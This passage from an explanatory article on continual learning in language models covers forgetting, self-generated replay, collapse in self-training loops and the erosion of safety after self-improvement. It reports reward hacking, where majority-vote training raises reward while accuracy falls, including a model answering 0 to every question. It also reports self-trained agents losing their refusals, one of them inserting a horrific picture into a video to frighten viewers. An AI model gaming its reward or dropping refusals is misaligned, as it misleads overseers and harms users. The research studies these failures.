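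A model trained with GRPO on the same 200 Countdown questions kept its HellaSwag score. Overfitting to a small training set therefore can't be the whole cause of the forgetting, unless ES overfits in a more damaging way than GRPO does. Ba and colleagues did not test the overfitting explanation by rerunning the Countdown experiment with more questions.

### Comparing the settings

To compare the runs on a common scale, we can divide the squared distance from the random-walk formula by the number of weights and take the square root. This gives α√(T/N), the typical random change in one weight. The last two columns cover the experiments by Ba and colleagues, with the number of updates estimated from the size of each dataset and their batch size of 64 questions.

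| | Countdown | Four tasks in sequence | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (weights) | 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 1.5 to 7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training questions | 200 | 200 per task | About 7,500 | About 40,000 |
| Population | 30 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00075 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Updates | 500 | 400 | About 230 | About 630 |
| Typical change per weight | 0.0020 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |
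| Older abilities, single attempts | HellaSwag down about 10% | MMLU down 3.7 points, IFEval up 2.2 | Average change of −0.5 to +1.4 points | Average up 1.1 points |

The two experiments with clear losses used few training questions and also moved each weight roughly two to four times as far as the others did, so they fit the overfitting and drift explanations equally well. The ratios to GRPO don't show this larger movement, because they also depend on how far GRPO moved. Ba and colleagues have shown that ES can move a model much further than GRPO without much forgetting, but they didn't test drift as large as in those two experiments.

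To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to repeat the Countdown run with the same model, learning rate, population and number of updates, but with new puzzles at every update, which a program can generate in almost unlimited numbers. If HellaSwag accuracy still fell, overfitting to a small set of questions could not be the reason.

A companion run would keep the original 200 puzzles and raise the population from 30 to 480. In the random-walk model, this cuts the random drift to a quarter without changing the average size of the useful step. If the losses shrank, drift would be the more likely cause. Another check would be to add random noise of the same size to the untrained model, which can't have overfitted to anything. This would take little compute. All of these runs would need a broad set of tests, because MMLU and IFEval scores moved in opposite directions in the same model.

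Until someone does this, drift seems at least as likely an explanation as overfitting. Random movement alone lowered general scores in the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, and we would expect such movement from an update rule that changes weights the task doesn't use. Either explanation is a reason to stop early. In the Countdown run, the last 300 updates added almost nothing to the new skill while the old one kept declining.

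### Evolving code instead of weights

Some evolutionary systems avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It changes the software around its language model, such as the tools for editing files and the procedure for checking a solution, while the model itself stays fixed.

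The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of the versions it produces. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, and the parent proposes and writes a change to its own code. The system then tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. High-scoring agents and those with few children are more likely to be picked as parents, but any agent in the archive can be. A version that looks unpromising can therefore lead to a better one several generations later. Over 80 rounds, the score on a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

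A child can still be worse than its parent at something the tests don't cover, but the archive keeps the parent's code. ES, by contrast, throws away its variants after each update and overwrites the one model it is training.

A developer could keep old versions of an ES model too. A full copy of a seven-billion-weight model takes about 14 gigabytes, but a program could instead save only the random seeds and z-scores that determine each ES update, then rebuild any earlier version from the original weights, apart from small rounding differences. However, an archive of code or weights only makes old abilities recoverable. If one version is good at Python and a later one has lost that skill but gained another, restoring the old version means giving up the new skill.

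## Can a model protect old knowledge by rehearsing text it generates?

Replay can help a model keep old skills while it learns new ones, but replay needs old training data. For a language model, that data can be trillions of words, and the person fine-tuning the model often doesn't have it. Meta, for example, released the weights of its Llama 3 models without the text it had trained them on.

A language model can generate a substitute for its original training data. Pretraining teaches it to give high probability to text like that data, so text sampled from the model resembles the data. Before an update, a developer can freeze a copy of the model, have the copy generate some text, and train the model on a mixture of that text and the new data.

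### Early versions

Robins proposed a simple form of this, called pseudorehearsal, in 1995. He fed random noise into a trained network, recorded its outputs, and added these input-output pairs to the training data for the next task. The pairs contained no old data, but they reflected how the old network behaved, and training on them partly prevented forgetting. According to *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules* (2021), noise works for simple networks but fails for deep image networks because it looks nothing like real images.

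A language model can write realistic inputs as well as outputs. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 both to answer questions and to write whole training examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer. Before each new task, the model wrote examples of the earlier ones. After five tasks, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average score of 51.5%. Adding generated examples equal to 20% of the new data raised it to 74.3%, and adding real examples equal to 5% raised it to 74.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that real examples are much more efficient. But when they reversed the order of the tasks, the generated examples scored higher, at 76.9% compared with 75.9%.

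They also noticed that old tasks can fade out of the generated text. Suppose the generated examples equal 1% of the new data. The first task then makes up about 1% of the training data for the second task, but only about 0.01% for the third, because the model is imitating a mixture in which the first task was already rare. They reduced the problem by giving each task its own marker, which prompts the model to write examples of that task.

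In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), Huang, Cui and colleagues applied the idea to larger models. They gave the original model two sample exercises and had it write similar ones, then had the latest version of the model rewrite the answers. They trained Llama-2-7b on five tasks in sequence and scored its answers by word overlap with reference answers. The final average was 19.0 without replay, 50.3 when replaying a tenth of the real data, and 52.2 when replaying generated exercises. Training on all five tasks at once gave 53.1.

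### Self-generated text compared with real data

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek and colleagues did without sample exercises. Their frozen model starts from a marker at the beginning of a blank text and writes whatever comes next. The training loss is

L = L_new + λ · L_replay

where L_new is the loss on the new data and λ sets the weight of the replay. They tried two versions of L_replay. One is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the generated text, and the other is KL(base‖new) on that text. On average, both push the model in the same direction:

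KL(base‖new) = E[ln p_base(x)] − E[ln p_new(x)]

Here x is text sampled from the base model. The first term stays the same during training, so reducing the KL requires making the sampled text more probable under the new model, which is what ordinary training does. The KL version is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of treating the sampled one as the only right answer.

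In one test, a model with two million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and do modular addition, in that order. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot none of them when it rehearsed examples generated by a frozen copy of itself.

In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Self-generated text prevented forgetting about as well as the real pretraining text when used with the KL penalty, and only slightly less well with the ordinary loss. Many developers expect LoRA to protect old knowledge, but the model learned less mathematics and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

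They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Although Llama is a chat model, without a prompt it still generated text like its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an account of Cinderella and some Python code. Applying a KL penalty on such text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Llama's pretraining data wasn't available, so they compared the generated text with data from another model, OLMo 3. With the KL penalty, the OLMo data worked equally well. Ordinary training on the OLMo data, however, caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because it taught Llama to imitate unfamiliar text, whereas the KL penalty only kept Llama's predictions about that text from changing.

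Most of these experiments used a single new task and models with at most 46 million weights. Only the Llama test used a model with more than a billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

### Model size and learning rate

Replay can't help much if a model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about two to four bits per weight, so a model with six million weights can hold roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained models of this size mainly on English and then trained them on Spanish. With replay, a model that had seen 20 tokens per weight in pretraining improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English.

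Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but replay had a larger effect than size. Some developers train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight because small models are cheap to run. These models may have little capacity left for later updates.

A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but at a tenth of the learning rate, a model needs about ten times as many steps to learn the same material. With replay, the models could train at a high learning rate without forgetting much.

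### The mixing ratio and its cost

By default, Marek and colleagues used one replay text for every four new ones. At that ratio, a developer with 10 million tokens of new text would need the frozen copy to generate 2.5 million tokens, which would make up 20% of the mixture. To estimate the compute, we can count one token's forward pass through the model as one unit. Training on a token takes about three units because it also requires a gradient.

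| Step | Tokens | Units per token | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on new text | 10 million | 3 | 30 million |
| Generate replay text | 2.5 million | 1 | 2.5 million |
| Get the frozen copy's probabilities for the KL penalty | 2.5 million | 1 | 2.5 million |
| Train on replay text | 2.5 million | 3 | 7.5 million |

Replaying generated text adds 12.5 million units, or about 42%. Replaying stored real text with the ordinary loss would add 25%. Generated replay may add more than 42% to the time, because a model generates text one token at a time. Still, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would raise the total from 30 million units to about 300 million.

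The share of replay text doesn't have to match its weight in the loss. In the mathematics test, λ was 10, so the average replay loss counted ten times as much as the average loss on new text. If the program instead averages the loss over all the texts in one batch, a 20% share of replay text is equivalent to a λ of 0.25.

### Choosing what to rehearse

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested whether replay also protects abilities that the replay text doesn't cover. They wrote a "Task Bank" describing four tasks: general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and yes-or-no reading questions. A frozen copy of the model wrote multiple-choice questions and answers from these descriptions. The model then trained on these questions and answers along with 1,024 medical exam questions. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on four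 other tasks that the researchers had kept out of the bank.

| Model | No replay | Real examples of the bank tasks | Self-generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −6.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −4.4 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.5 | −1.3 | +0.8 |

The self-generated examples did better than the real ones at every size. The experiment doesn't show why, but the model's own answers may have required smaller changes to its probabilities. Huang and colleagues had similarly found that real questions worked better for replay when the model rewrote the answers.

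At every size, the model got slightly worse on at least one of the four outside tasks, which the averages don't show. After training, the 4-billion-weight model still correctly answered 96.0% of the outside questions it had answered correctly before, compared with 88.7% for the smallest model.

More varied replay text protected old knowledge better. Using all four bank tasks preserved 3.0 to 4.4 points more of the previously correct answers than the better of two half-banks. In a separate test with a different new task, replaying only one bank task barely helped. Scores on the outside tasks fell by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.3 without replay.

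Cho and colleagues also let the model choose two of the four bank tasks after reading about the new task. The 4-billion-weight model kept 95.7% of its correct answers this way, compared with 92.9% when the tasks were chosen at random, but the smaller models gained nothing. In a single run, a 1.7-billion-weight model invented extra tasks for the bank, and its score on arithmetic word problems then fell from 78.3% to 19.5%. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the marking program could no longer find a number in many of the answers. The run had no comparison with an unchanged bank, so the invented tasks may not have caused the drop.

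Replay can also displace new examples. When 59 of 256 training examples were self-generated replay, the largest drop in score on an outside task shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on medical questions fell from 1.2 to 0.5. These are averages of only two runs. Replay doesn't always slow new learning, though. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that mixing real general text into fine-tuning made models with eight billion weights better at web navigation and at answering questions in Basque.

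### Why a frozen copy works better

Training on replay text that the current model generates during the update would have no effect on average, just as on-policy training stops changing a model whose answers are all correct. Suppose the new training has cut the probability of a correct statement from 2% to 1%. The current model writes that statement 1% of the time, so training on its output keeps the probability at 1% on average. A copy frozen before the update still writes it 2% of the time, so training on the copy's output raises the probability back toward 2%. The KL penalty also needs a frozen copy, because the current model's KL from itself is always zero.

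The best copy to freeze depends on what the developer wants to keep. The original release has no damage from later updates but lacks the skills they added. Huang and colleagues therefore used two versions. The original model wrote the exercises, because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to follow examples in a prompt. The latest version then wrote the answers, because it had learned the tasks. Leaving out this step increased forgetting.

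*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses the latest saved version of the model to answer stored prompts and discards answers that score poorly. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average drop on earlier tasks was 13.9 points without replay, 2.3 with a 1% replay budget and 0.7 with 10%. This approach needs old prompts and a way to score the answers.

Developers can also mix generated text with original training data. Jupiter-N is a model based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of text generated by the unmodified Nemotron model and some of Nemotron's original post-training data, which is public.

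### What self-generated replay can miss

A model can't rehearse knowledge that never appears in the text its frozen copy generates. For example, a chat model given an empty prompt mostly writes web-style text, and rehearsing that text may do little to preserve chat behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

Rare facts are a particular problem. If a fact appears in one of every million generated texts, the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 texts is

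1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

A model would have to generate about three million texts to have a 95% chance of including such a rare fact. The method in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) generates only 300 before each task. Its settings make less likely words more common but exclude the least likely words at each step. A random sample of real pretraining text would also miss most rare facts, but a developer with the real text could search it for the ones that matter. A fact missing from the replay text may still survive, since replay protected some tasks outside the bank, but nobody has shown that replay protects isolated facts in this way.

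The model also rehearses any mistakes in the text it generates. One passage that GPT-2 generated for Sun and colleagues places Gaddafi's regime in Libya in the 1850s. Other examples mixed up tasks, pairing an ordinary description of a television cast with a question about whether the review was positive or negative. Cho and colleagues checked the format of generated questions but not whether the answers were right. Replay can also work against a correction. If the new data names a country's new prime minister, text from the frozen copy may still name the old one.

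Over many updates, each frozen copy has trained on text from earlier copies, which could lead to model collapse. Cho and colleagues tested two updates in a row in one run with their smallest model. The worst drop on an outside task was 12.7 points with self-generated replay and 8.8 points without replay. Adding the first new task to the bank before the second update reduced that drop to 3.7 points, but the worst drop on a bank task grew from 5.5 to 9.8 points.

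## What goes wrong when self-training runs for many rounds?

Cho and colleagues tested self-generated replay over only two consecutive updates, while a self-improving system might go through hundreds. Over that many rounds, the score that guides training can drift away from what the developers wanted. How soon this happens depends partly on whether something outside the model checks its work.

### A closed loop: Absolute Zero

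Most self-training methods start from questions that people wrote, but *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses none. A single model invents programming tasks, solves them and trains on the results, while a Python interpreter runs the code to check the work. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, so that the input [3, 4, 10] gives 14. The model practises three kinds of task:

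- **Deduction:** The model sees the program and the list, and predicts 14.
- **Abduction:** The model sees the program and 14, and has to find a list that gives 14. The list [14] would also count as correct.
- **Induction:** The model sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Further examples, which it hasn't seen, test the result.

A round of training on deduction works like this:

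1. The model looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the new program twice. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, gives two different outputs or uses certain risky software packages.
3. The same model tries to solve the task, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both its proposing and its solving.

The model earns 1 for a correct solution and gets a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. Its reward for proposing a task depends on s, the share of attempts that solved it:

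r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

If the model attempts each task eight times, a task it solves four times gets a reward of 0.5, and a task it solves only once gets 0.875. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

Python calculates the answer to each deduction task, so the model can't train on wrong answers it produced itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, without any mathematics questions in its training, and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks. After 200 steps, the models with 7 and 14 billion weights were still getting better at the kinds of task they practised, while a model with 3 billion weights had levelled off.

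The checker only prevents losses in the abilities it checks. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general version of Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, its average scores rose, but its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ fell from 73.2% to 71.3%.

### When the model is its own judge

For many questions, no program can check the answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) instead uses a majority vote in reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. If nine of 16 attempts give the answer 12, the program rewards those nine, even if the right answer is 15.

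He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the KL penalty that holds the model near its previous version. Training to completion on one vote would give

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% probability rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the model becomes just as sure of a wrong answer.

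To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems using majority votes instead of the true answers. At first it did at least as well as a model trained on the true answers. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They tried many training settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Other methods reward the model's own confidence, and they failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty about each word led to repetition, because a repeated word is easy to predict.

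*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why majority votes work as well as they do at first. Each training step combines updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. Wrong votes on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the useful parts of the updates add up. In one batch, the combined update made a correct answer more likely on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong.

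Across five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels didn't change the direction, but reversing the same share using a rule based on answer length did. Even in these experiments, the model trained on true answers finished ahead.

Errors that recur across many questions are therefore much more dangerous than isolated ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel. All its attempts at each question gave 0, so both answers received the full reward.

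He and colleagues found early evidence that training with rewards from outside the model avoids this kind of collapse. Such training uses tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

### Collapse with an outside checker

An outside checker does not give full protection, however. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on programming problems, using a program that marked each solution right or wrong. The main experiments had ten consecutive training runs of 20 steps, each normally starting from the weights the previous one produced. The task stayed the same throughout.

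Performance typically rose and then fell during a run. For the 7-billion-weight model, the average run peaked at 34.3% of solutions correct and ended at 16.6%. In one longer run, the score climbed from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps but was close to zero by step 200.

Lin tried several remedies. A control system called CARE compared each run's final score with its peak, then selected which weights to keep and set the length of the next run. An early-stopping rule carried forward the best checkpoint and limited the next run to about three steps more than the previous run had needed to reach its peak. A third remedy replaced the basic REINFORCE algorithm with GRPO. The table gives the average score after ten runs.

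| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO alone | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

None of these stopped the collapse. Even the best method finished, on average, below the 25% that the untrained 7-billion-weight model had scored. GRPO helped carry progress from one run to the next, but within a run the score still fell by about 17 points from its peak to the end. Combining GRPO with early stopping beat GRPO alone in two of three chains, but the third chain dropped to zero in its last run.

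KL penalties didn't help either. In a test with three runs of 50 steps, models with a penalty finished every run at 10% or below. Lin suggests the penalty tied each new run to weights that the previous run had damaged.

The score fell so quickly that checks between runs came too late. On average, about 78% of the drop happened in a single step, and the score fell below 30% of its peak around step 17 of 20. But keeping a good checkpoint can limit the damage. In the longer experiment, a new run from the step 50 checkpoint finished at 81%, while one from step 150 finished at zero.

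The size of these losses is uncertain. Models that had gone through five runs averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out problems and 41.5% on another. But the rise and fall appeared with several random seeds, at both model sizes, and in one short run with a different model, Gemma-3-4B.

### Four failures that look alike

Lin's models lost a skill they were still practising, so this wasn't catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. Lin thinks training narrowed the models to a few brittle ways of solving problems, but the main experiments tracked only the share of correct solutions, not how varied the solutions were. A falling score can have several causes, and each needs a different test.

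| Failure | What happens | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | New training damages an older skill | The score on an earlier task falls below its previous best |
| Loss of diversity | The model concentrates on a few kinds of answer | The score with many attempts falls while the single-attempt score holds or rises |
| Reward hacking | The model finds a way to score well without doing the task | The reward rises while independently checked accuracy falls |
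| Model collapse | Generated data replaces human data over several generations | Rare material disappears and the error on new human-written text rises |

He and colleagues use "model collapse" for the drop in accuracy under self-judged rewards, which in this table is reward hacking.

A model's single-attempt score can rise while its answers become less diverse. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems half the time. Its expected score is 50% with one attempt per problem and 99.6% with eight. After more training, it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so it scores 60% with either one attempt or eight.

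In 2024, Wu and colleagues named one such pattern "self-improvement reversal". According to Lin's summary of their results, repeated fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy but made the models' answers less varied and hurt performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The models improved on easier problems but not on harder ones. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers, so the pattern isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

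### Model collapse

Model collapse can happen even if every generated text is accurate. Suppose a collection has ten texts, each on a different topic. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes ten new texts, choosing a topic at random each time. The chance that a given topic doesn't come up is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

On average, only about 6.5 topics survive the first round. If the next model trains only on the new texts, it can't write about the missing topics, because it has never seen them. Let V be the chance that two texts drawn at random (with replacement) have different topics. With n texts per round, its average after t rounds is

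V(t) = V(0) · (1 − 1/n)^t

For ten texts, V starts at 90% and falls to an average of 31% after ten rounds. A larger sample slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Real models also make mistakes, which the next generation learns.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the one before it. Later generations produced more and more errors. A passage that began with church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours by the ninth generation. The damage was much milder when they kept 10% of the original data.

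Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They tested both replacing the data in each round and adding each round's generated data to everything collected before. In linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grew steadily when the data was replaced, but was at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's error when the data accumulated. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same contrast. In the example with ten topics, keeping the original texts ensures that every model is trained on each topic at least once.

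Generated data can still do harm when real data is kept, though. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found in a regression setting that even a small fixed share of generated data can keep a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with the earlier reply, because an error can stay within a limit and still be higher than with real data alone.

Checking answers therefore solves only part of the problem in a self-training loop, because a checker can remove wrong answers from the training data but can't bring back topics the model no longer writes about.

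### Gains that appear without learning

Some of the apparent gains from self-training may come from random variation in test scores. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by testing an unchanged copy of Qwen3-8B more than once, as if it had been trained between tests. Any gain or loss in its score had to be measurement error.

In one comparison, the unchanged model answered the same 200 mathematics problems twice, always choosing the most probable next word. Six answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, as if the model had learned some problems and forgotten others. Most of these changes came from small differences in how the computer grouped the requests, and processing the requests one at a time removed about three-quarters of the changes.

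Another common test counts a problem as newly learned if the original model never solved it and the trained model solves it at least once. On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model failed 25 in all of its first 128 attempts at each. In another 128 attempts at each, the same model solved seven of those 25 once. The test would therefore count 28% of the previously unsolved problems as newly learned, even though the model had not changed.

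Xu and colleagues replaced the test with a stricter one. They pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. For each problem, they then tested whether the trained model succeeded more often than chance would explain, correcting for the number of problems tested. To check the method, they treated each of the 11 evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, and found no gains.

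They then trained models for three rounds, changing only how they chose the training answers. STaR kept answers that matched the true solution, the second method kept those that won a majority vote, and the third used correct answers from a stronger model. "Hard problems" are the 22 that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Source of training answers | Change in accuracy, in points | Problems with a real gain, out of 60 | Hard problems with a real gain, out of 22 |
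|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| True answers (STaR), one run | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Stronger model, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |

Some gains from self-training therefore survived, but mostly on problems that the model could already sometimes solve. Majority-voting results also varied a lot between runs of the same method, so a single run is weak evidence. The original model had failed every attempt on only ten of the hard problems, which is too few to show whether training on the stronger model's answers taught it anything entirely new.

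Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. Xu and colleagues measured this on 1,163 problems that the original model solved roughly half the time, where changes are easiest to see. STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but 106 problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved. The same drop happened on 88 problems with majority voting, and typically on eight with an unchanged model. Under each method, more than half of the losses were larger than any change in the unchanged model. Because the researchers chose these problems for their sensitivity to change, the numbers don't show how much a model would forget on ordinary questions.

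*Phantom Gains* tests the researchers' own versions of these methods, not other teams' published results, so it doesn't show what share of published gains is real. It also covers only one model and three rounds of fine-tuning with LoRA, and longer training might teach the model more or damage it more.

Another experiment used majority votes as the reward for reinforcement learning, and in all three runs the model ended up repeating itself endlessly on the AIME test. In one run, the vote's accuracy on the training questions rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the final breakdown, even as the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

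## Does safety training survive self-improvement?

After pretraining, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. These refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so new training can damage them too, especially if the new data contains no harmful requests.

Safety can decline even when the new data are harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it on one of three ordinary tasks, and tested it on three collections of harmful requests. It gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of them after training on school mathematics problems, 46.4% after training on Python programming, and 6.2% after training to label film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers treat the decline as catastrophic forgetting, with refusal as the old task and the new data as the new task.

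### Forgetting or a preference for compliance?

The training examples suggest another explanation. Each one pairs a request with a full answer, and none shows a refusal, so the model may learn to prefer complying with whatever people ask. This differs from forgetting in the strict sense, where the model loses the ability to refuse as a side effect of changes made for another purpose.

One way to tell whether a model has forgotten which requests are harmful or has changed how it responds to them is to ask it which ones are harmful. If it still labels them correctly but answers them anyway, it has kept the knowledge and changed its behaviour. A researcher could also train the model on plain text that contains no requests, using updates of the same size. If refusals decline just as much, examples of compliance weren't needed to cause the decline. How quickly refusals return with retraining is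 less informative, because a few examples could either revive an old skill or teach the model to stop complying.

The three datasets don't settle the question. The mathematics and film-review sets each had 5,000 examples, and both paired requests with answers, so exposure to answered requests can't by itself explain a tenfold difference. But a worked solution is much longer than a one-word label, so it gives the model more practice at writing helpful answers and probably changes the weights more.

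### Safety after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful, unintended change that arises from an agent's self-improvement. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it uses to produce an answer).

To study changes in the weights, they compared published models before and after self-training. Four of these came from Absolute Zero, in which a model invents and solves its own programming tasks. For the first three benchmarks in the table, a judge rated the model's answers to harmful requests, and the score is the share rated safe. For RedCode-Gen, the score is the share of requests for malicious code that the model refused. Only the Coder models were tested on RedCode-Gen.

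| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

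All 14 scores fell. The drops on SALAD-Bench are too large to be due to chance, because it has more than 21,000 requests. Shao and colleagues examined the tasks and solutions that one of the models had generated for itself and found nothing harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

These results are weaker evidence about safety training than they look. Two of the models were base models with little or no safety training, and all four already gave many unsafe answers. A "safe" answer from such a model may be a failed attempt at the harmful task rather than a refusal. HEx-PHI, for example, counts an answer as unsafe only if it fully carries out the harmful instruction. A model that gets better at solving problems could therefore score as less safe even if it refuses just as often.

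This objection applies less to RedCode-Gen, because broken or irrelevant code doesn't count as a refusal. On that test, the Coder models went from refusing almost a third of requests to refusing very few.

AgentGen is a better test of whether safety training survives, because it started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. AgentGen generates simulated environments and planning tasks. After self-training, the model's safety score also fell on a benchmark of 2,000 cases in which an agent uses tools.

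SEAgent learns to operate desktop software by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of 140 risky tasks before this training and 55.3% after it. The original agent would explicitly refuse harmful instructions, but the trained agent carried out a request to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

Some of this increase could come from greater skill, because SEAgent also became much better at ordinary tasks. Its success rate with the VLC media player, for example, rose from 11.8% to 35.3%. However, GPT-4o separately judged whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, and the rate of unsafe intent also rose in most categories.

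The results for individual categories are less reliable because each category had only about 14 tasks. The unsafe rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHAs, which are meant to keep bots out. The two phishing percentages also can't both be based on the same number of tasks.

### Does on-policy training keep refusals better?

Reinforcement learning usually preserved other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did in the experiments described earlier. Chen and colleagues included safety tests in that comparison, but the averages we gave combine the safety results with results for other skills.

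In a small direct test with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, Shao and colleagues collected the problems the model had solved correctly during Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning, then trained the original model on them with supervised fine-tuning. The original model gave safe answers 70.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 52.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

They conclude that the pressure to optimize for a task may be a main cause of the decline, since the data were harmless. The result also fits the explanation based on on-policy data, because the saved solutions came from successive versions of the model and most were off-policy for the original model that trained on them. But the researchers tested only one model and give no task score for the fine-tuned version, which may have lost more safety because its weights changed more.

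They also tried to repair the 7-billion-weight base model after self-improvement with a short round of safety training on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. This raised the share of safe answers on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering most of the 4.5 points the model had lost, but the gain was only 13 answers out of 400. They don't report whether the repair affected the model's coding or mathematics.

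### Changes outside the weights

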